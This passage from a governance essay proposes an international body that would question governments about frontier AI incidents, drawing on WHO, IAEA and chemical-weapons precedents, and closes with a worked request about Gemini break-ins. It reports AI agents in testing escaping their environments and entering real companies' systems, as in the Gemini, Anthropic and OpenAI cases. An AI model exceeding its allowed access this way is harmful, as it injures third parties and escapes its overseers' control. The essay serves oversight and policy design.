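WHO questions the state where the outbreak is allegedly occurring. An AI incident can involve the home states of the developer, a contractor and the victims, as well as the state where the computers are located. The developer's home state is usually the most useful one to question, because its courts and regulators have the best chance of getting the records. An AI body should also write to the others, since a victim's government may be able to confirm a break-in that the developer hasn't noticed.

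Each state would need an office that can be reached at any hour, like the IHR's national focal points. Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could fill this role for the channel between the US and China. An office that only forwards emails would lose much of the available time, as Australia's government did with OpenAI's warning about Medicare.

If the treaty copied the 24-hour deadline in Article 10, the focal point would have to reach the right people at the company, ask the question, read the reply and clear it with other ministries within that time. If this work took 12 hours, the company would have the remaining 12 to answer. A state can therefore promise an answer within 24 hours only if its law lets it compel the developer to answer sooner. Triolo similarly thinks that, for the American-Chinese channel, both governments would first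 need laws requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Existing laws are too slow for this. California normally gives developers 15 days to report, and New York will give them 72 hours. In both cases the report goes to the state government, which has no duty to inform the federal government. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, but it has no obligation to get them within a day for an international body.

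Health ministries also depend on other people for information, and the IHR leave it unclear whether a private laboratory's result counts as "available" to the state. But a ministry can usually send its own doctors to a hospital and take its own samples, whereas a government that wants to know what an AI agent did in May has to ask the company for the transcript. An AI treaty should therefore state that available information includes whatever the developer holds, because otherwise a government could meet every deadline by choosing not to ask for it.

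Different questions would need different deadlines. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to search its test records, while OpenAI reviewed past runs for about three weeks before it recorded the Medicare intrusion. The treaty could require a first reply within 24 hours, containing whatever the government and the company already knew, and a full answer to specific questions within 72 hours. Requests for a wider search could have longer. The company should also have to stop deleting relevant records as soon as the question arrives, because it can erase a transcript in seconds, whereas a virus remains in a patient's blood for a while whatever the ministry does.

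### What counts as an answer

During the 2004 bird flu scare, WHO's office in Manila wanted health authorities to show that they had investigated a rumour before it accepted their denial. An AI body would need the same standard, written into its rules. To reply sufficiently, a government would have to name the company, the records searched and the period they covered, and state what the AI system did and whether it was still running. It would also have to list which victims had heard about the incident and when.

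In its reply, the government should state whether it checked the company's account or only forwarded it. Officials could ask a public testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to read the transcripts before replying. This would take longer than a day, but other governments would get something more reliable than a company's opinion of its own conduct.

A denial needs the most detail, because there may be nobody at the company who knows enough to say "nothing happened." The company can instead say "we searched these runs from these weeks and found no such intrusion," which someone could later test. Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four after its first search, and the first count could be wrong without anyone being dishonest.

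### After an unsatisfactory answer

WHO's main recourse against an uncooperative state is to share what it knows with other governments. Under the amended IHR, it "should" do this when a state declines its help and the risk is large enough. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have stronger legal powers, but their record is less encouraging than those powers suggest.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each state declares its material, and inspectors visit the declared sites. If the state's information and explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection at other locations. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the agency became much more willing to use outside information, including intelligence from other governments.

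North Korea was the main test of these powers. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so more often than it admitted, and American satellite pictures showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported it to the United Nations Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The agency never carried out the special inspection, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

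The IAEA still managed to compare a state's declaration with physical evidence, find a discrepancy and report it publicly. An AI body that could only ask questions would rarely be able to do the same.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets member states question one another, either directly or through the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The questioned state has ten days to reply. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia met the deadline, but it replied largely with questions of its own and the exchange settled nothing. This is a good reason for an AI treaty to define what counts as a sufficient answer.

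Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, though it can shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them and lead the other state to demand one in return.

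If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft treaty that applies similar ideas to AI. Under Article X, a new agency, the ISIA, would combine information from individuals with what governments learn through their own satellites and other technical means. Its Executive Council could then ask for more information, even from countries outside the treaty, or by majority vote order a challenge inspection. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

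| Rules | Time to answer a question | Strongest response to a poor answer | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 24 hours | Share information with other states | Routine questions |
| IAEA | No single deadline | Seek a special inspection and report to the Security Council | North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | Challenge inspection on a member's demand | No known challenge inspection |
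| Draft AI treaty | None stated in Article X | Challenge inspection by majority vote | Not in force |

The draft has some weaknesses as a procedure for incidents. The easiest step, questioning a state, is also the vaguest, because Article X sets no deadline for answering the council. Both the inspected country and the one that called for the inspection must approve the inspectors, so a reluctant government could reject anyone it expected to be thorough. The draft tries to prevent this by having the agency keep lists of inspectors approved in advance. It also caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, but the experience of chemical weapons inspectors suggests the cap is unlikely to matter.

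Inspection suits the draft's main targets, which include hidden chips and undeclared data centres. These are physical, use a lot of electricity, and can't easily be moved in 24 hours. Inspection would be much less useful for an incident like the Gemini break-ins. An inspector who entered the right building four months later would see rows of servers, and would still need the company to find and open the transcripts. For most incidents, a duty to preserve records and a right to read some of them would be more useful than a right to enter buildings.

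A new AI body would therefore do best to start with WHO's modest power to tell other governments about unofficial reports. It could use this power without inspectors or the consent of a state that doesn't reply. The power also gives governments a reason to reply, because otherwise other states hear only the informant's version.

### Protecting people who report

Under the IHR, WHO may hide a source's identity only where this is "duly justified". An AI body should do the reverse and keep every private source confidential unless the source agrees to be named. An engineer who reports the AI company they work for may be on a work visa, be bound by a non-disclosure agreement and have much of their savings in the company's shares. Ali Zaki was dismissed after he reported a new virus, which suggests that such an engineer might also lose their job.

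The draft treaty protects people who report much more than the IHR does. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations or other serious risks of human extinction in good faith, as well as relatives whom the disclosure puts at risk. It voids contracts that forbid such reports and offers asylum and safe passage. Retaliating by dismissing or prosecuting someone, or by cancelling their visa, would violate the treaty. Few governments seem likely to grant asylum routinely to one another's AI engineers, but they could agree to void the contracts without giving up much.

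Critics can fairly object that confidentiality often fails even when the law is good. If only six people saw a transcript, a question that mentions its contents narrows the search for the source to those six. The body could leave out details, as WHO does in the invented case of Velia, but it would then get vague answers. It could also wait until someone else has noticed the incident, or ask several companies the same question so that none of them knows which one the informant works for. Sometimes it should let the source decide whether to send the question. Some incidents would then go unexamined, but if the body exposed its first informant, others would be unlikely to come forward.

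### Planted reports, secrets and incidents without a trace

A rival company or government could invent an incident and send it to the body. Even a false report would take up the accused developer's staff time, and the developer's share price might fall if the news got out. The rule that keeps weakly supported cases open would make this easier.

The body can limit the harm by keeping its questions private at first and asking for a detail that someone can check, such as a server address or the time of an intrusion. It should not tell other governments about a report from a single anonymous source unless it has found some support for the report or the danger is extreme. WHO already tolerates false reports, since most of the bird flu rumours it followed up in 2004 were false. A saboteur can already send the same story to a newspaper, which may print it without checking it with any government.

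Trade and military secrets are a more serious obstacle. Triolo thinks how long the American-Chinese channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. But most useful questions can be answered without revealing secrets. If an agent entered a hospital's network on 4 May through a stolen password, other governments need to know that, but they do not need the model's weights or training methods. The body should also delay publishing details of a security hole until the victim has had time to close it.

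*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that officials who keep information secret identify the specific risk that justifies the secrecy and submit their decision to later review. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to states' replies to the body's questions. A state that withheld an answer would have to state its reason, such as military use. Governments would certainly misuse the military exception, but the body would have a written record of each claim.

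Some incidents go unnoticed outside the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the organisations it had broken into knew of the intrusions until the week the company announced them. No newspaper could have written about them in May, so the body would have had no report to ask about. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for the problem that the developers who can see a danger early have the least incentive to report it. They take this as an argument for mandatory reporting, and a power to question governments cannot replace such reporting.

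A questioning body could still spread one company's discovery to the others. In July 2026 this happened by luck, after OpenAI made its announcement about Hugging Face. That day, a body could have asked every government with a major developer whether any test in recent months had reached the open internet. Google might then have searched its runs a few days earlier, and its government would have known to ask what the company found. Asking many governments the same question is probably the most useful thing an AI body could do that WHO's procedure doesn't already include.

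### If the leading AI states refuse

The body would be of limited use without the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so no other government could readily compel the developers in the four break-ins of 2026 to hand over their transcripts. In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, citing sovereignty, even though those amendments gave WHO no power over any company.

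The American-Chinese channel shows how far the two governments are currently willing to go. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced it after a summit in September, together with a dialogue on "super intelligence". The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A right to receive warnings is weaker than a right to ask, because the government with the problem decides whether to mention it. Chris McGuire, a former official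 at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Neither government has ruled out all wider cooperation. Wei and Heim cite a 2025 action plan in which China's foreign ministry supported global sharing of information about AI threats, though they find it unclear how China would carry this out. A body could also start without the two leading states. It could question the governments of victims and contractors, just as WHO can learn of an outbreak from the country that receives an infected traveller. Australia could have confirmed the Medicare breach once OpenAI had told it, whatever the US government thought. But such a body would get most of its evidence from people who had seen only the damage.

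Governments sometimes accept after a disaster what they refused before it, as they did when they revised the IHR after SARS. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. Chatham House, the British institute that published the paper, recommends preparing tools for particular situations in advance, so that a response does not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty. Two inexpensive examples would be a standard list of questions and an up-to-date list of contacts. These cannot make a government answer, but not knowing whom to call would no longer be an excuse.

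### A worked request: the Gemini break-ins

Suppose the body existed on Friday, 18 September 2026, the United States belonged to it, and American law required developers to answer the government within 12 hours. That morning its staff read that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, and that Google had confirmed it.

The case passes the screening. AI was plainly a cause, and a shared fault may affect other developers. There is no sign of stolen weights or help with weapons. It is less clear whether Google was in control. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's view that this was not misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, because Gemini stopped once it identified the targets as real. But the fact that Gemini stopped on its own does not show that anyone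 at Google could have stopped it. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google heard about the break-ins from Irregular only in late July.

The press reports also leave gaps. Google has not named the victims or the version of Gemini, except to say that it was not the latest one. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the model reportedly retrieved no information, without giving the evidence. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* calls the victims AI companies, but the article gives no basis for this. The staff therefore draft six questions for the American focal point:

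1. On what dates did Gemini enter the three companies' systems, and in which countries are those systems?
2. Which version of Gemini did this, and does anyone still run it with access to the internet?
3. What did it read, copy or change, and which records support the answer?
4. How long did it continue after its transcript first indicated that a target was real, and could Google's or Irregular's staff have stopped it?
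5. When did Google inform each company and the federal authorities?
6. Has Irregular corrected the fault, and which other developers used the same test environment?

The body sends its request at 3 p.m. Washington time on Friday. By 3 a.m. on Saturday, Google must tell the government what it already knows, and by 3 p.m. that day the government must send the body a first reply. Full answers are due at 3 p.m. on Monday. The body also sends the sixth question to Israel, because Irregular is based in Tel Aviv. It cannot write to the victims' governments until it knows who the victims are. What follows is invented.

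In the first version, the United States confirms the incidents. Its first reply contains Google's statement and the dates. On Monday it adds the countries, the model version and a summary of the transcripts, but no official has read the transcripts themselves. The body tells the victims' governments at once and sends other states a description of the fault. It could truthfully publish this:

> The United States has confirmed that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies without permission in May 2026. According to Google's records, it copied no data. Neither the US government nor this body has examined those records.

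The AI body could not truthfully announce that the incidents did no harm, because that is Google's claim and a government does not verify it by forwarding it.

In the second version, the focal point replies on Saturday that it has "no information". This is odd, because Google says it informed federal authorities. Perhaps the agency that Google told never passed the news on, or perhaps the focal point did not ask. The body replies that a sufficient answer has to describe a search, and it asks which agencies and which people at Google the focal point has contacted. If nothing more arrives by Monday, it could publish this:

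> Google has publicly confirmed that its model entered three companies' systems. The United States has told us it has no information about the incidents. We have asked what searches it made and have received no reply.

If the body called the report unconfirmed, it would also have to mention Google's own confirmation. It could not accuse the government of hiding anything, or write "no evidence of harm" if nobody had shown it any evidence.

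In the third version, the United States refuses. It replies that the security of American companies is a domestic matter and that the test involved sensitive cyber capabilities. The body records both grounds and offers to accept an answer without technical details. When the government declines again, the body tells other states what it knows, so that they can ask their own companies about unexplained logins in May and their own developers about Irregular's tests. Its public statement would be short:

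> We asked the United States six questions about incidents that Google has confirmed, and it declined to answer. We do not know which countries the incidents affected or whether the fault has been corrected.

A refusal doesn't prove that the missing answers are bad. Israel might still answer the sixth question, and a victim might come forward after reading the statement.

In all three versions Google had already confirmed the main facts, because journalists had asked. The request would have been much more useful in June. Suppose an engineer at Irregular had noticed the open internet connection then and told the body in confidence. Google did not yet know of the break-ins, so both the company and the American government could have replied in good faith that they had no information. But if the body had named the test and the week in its question, Google would have had only a small set of transcripts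 to search, and it might have found the three intrusions within a day, as Anthropic later did with its own. Until then the body could have published nothing, since even saying that it had received a report might have identified the engineer.
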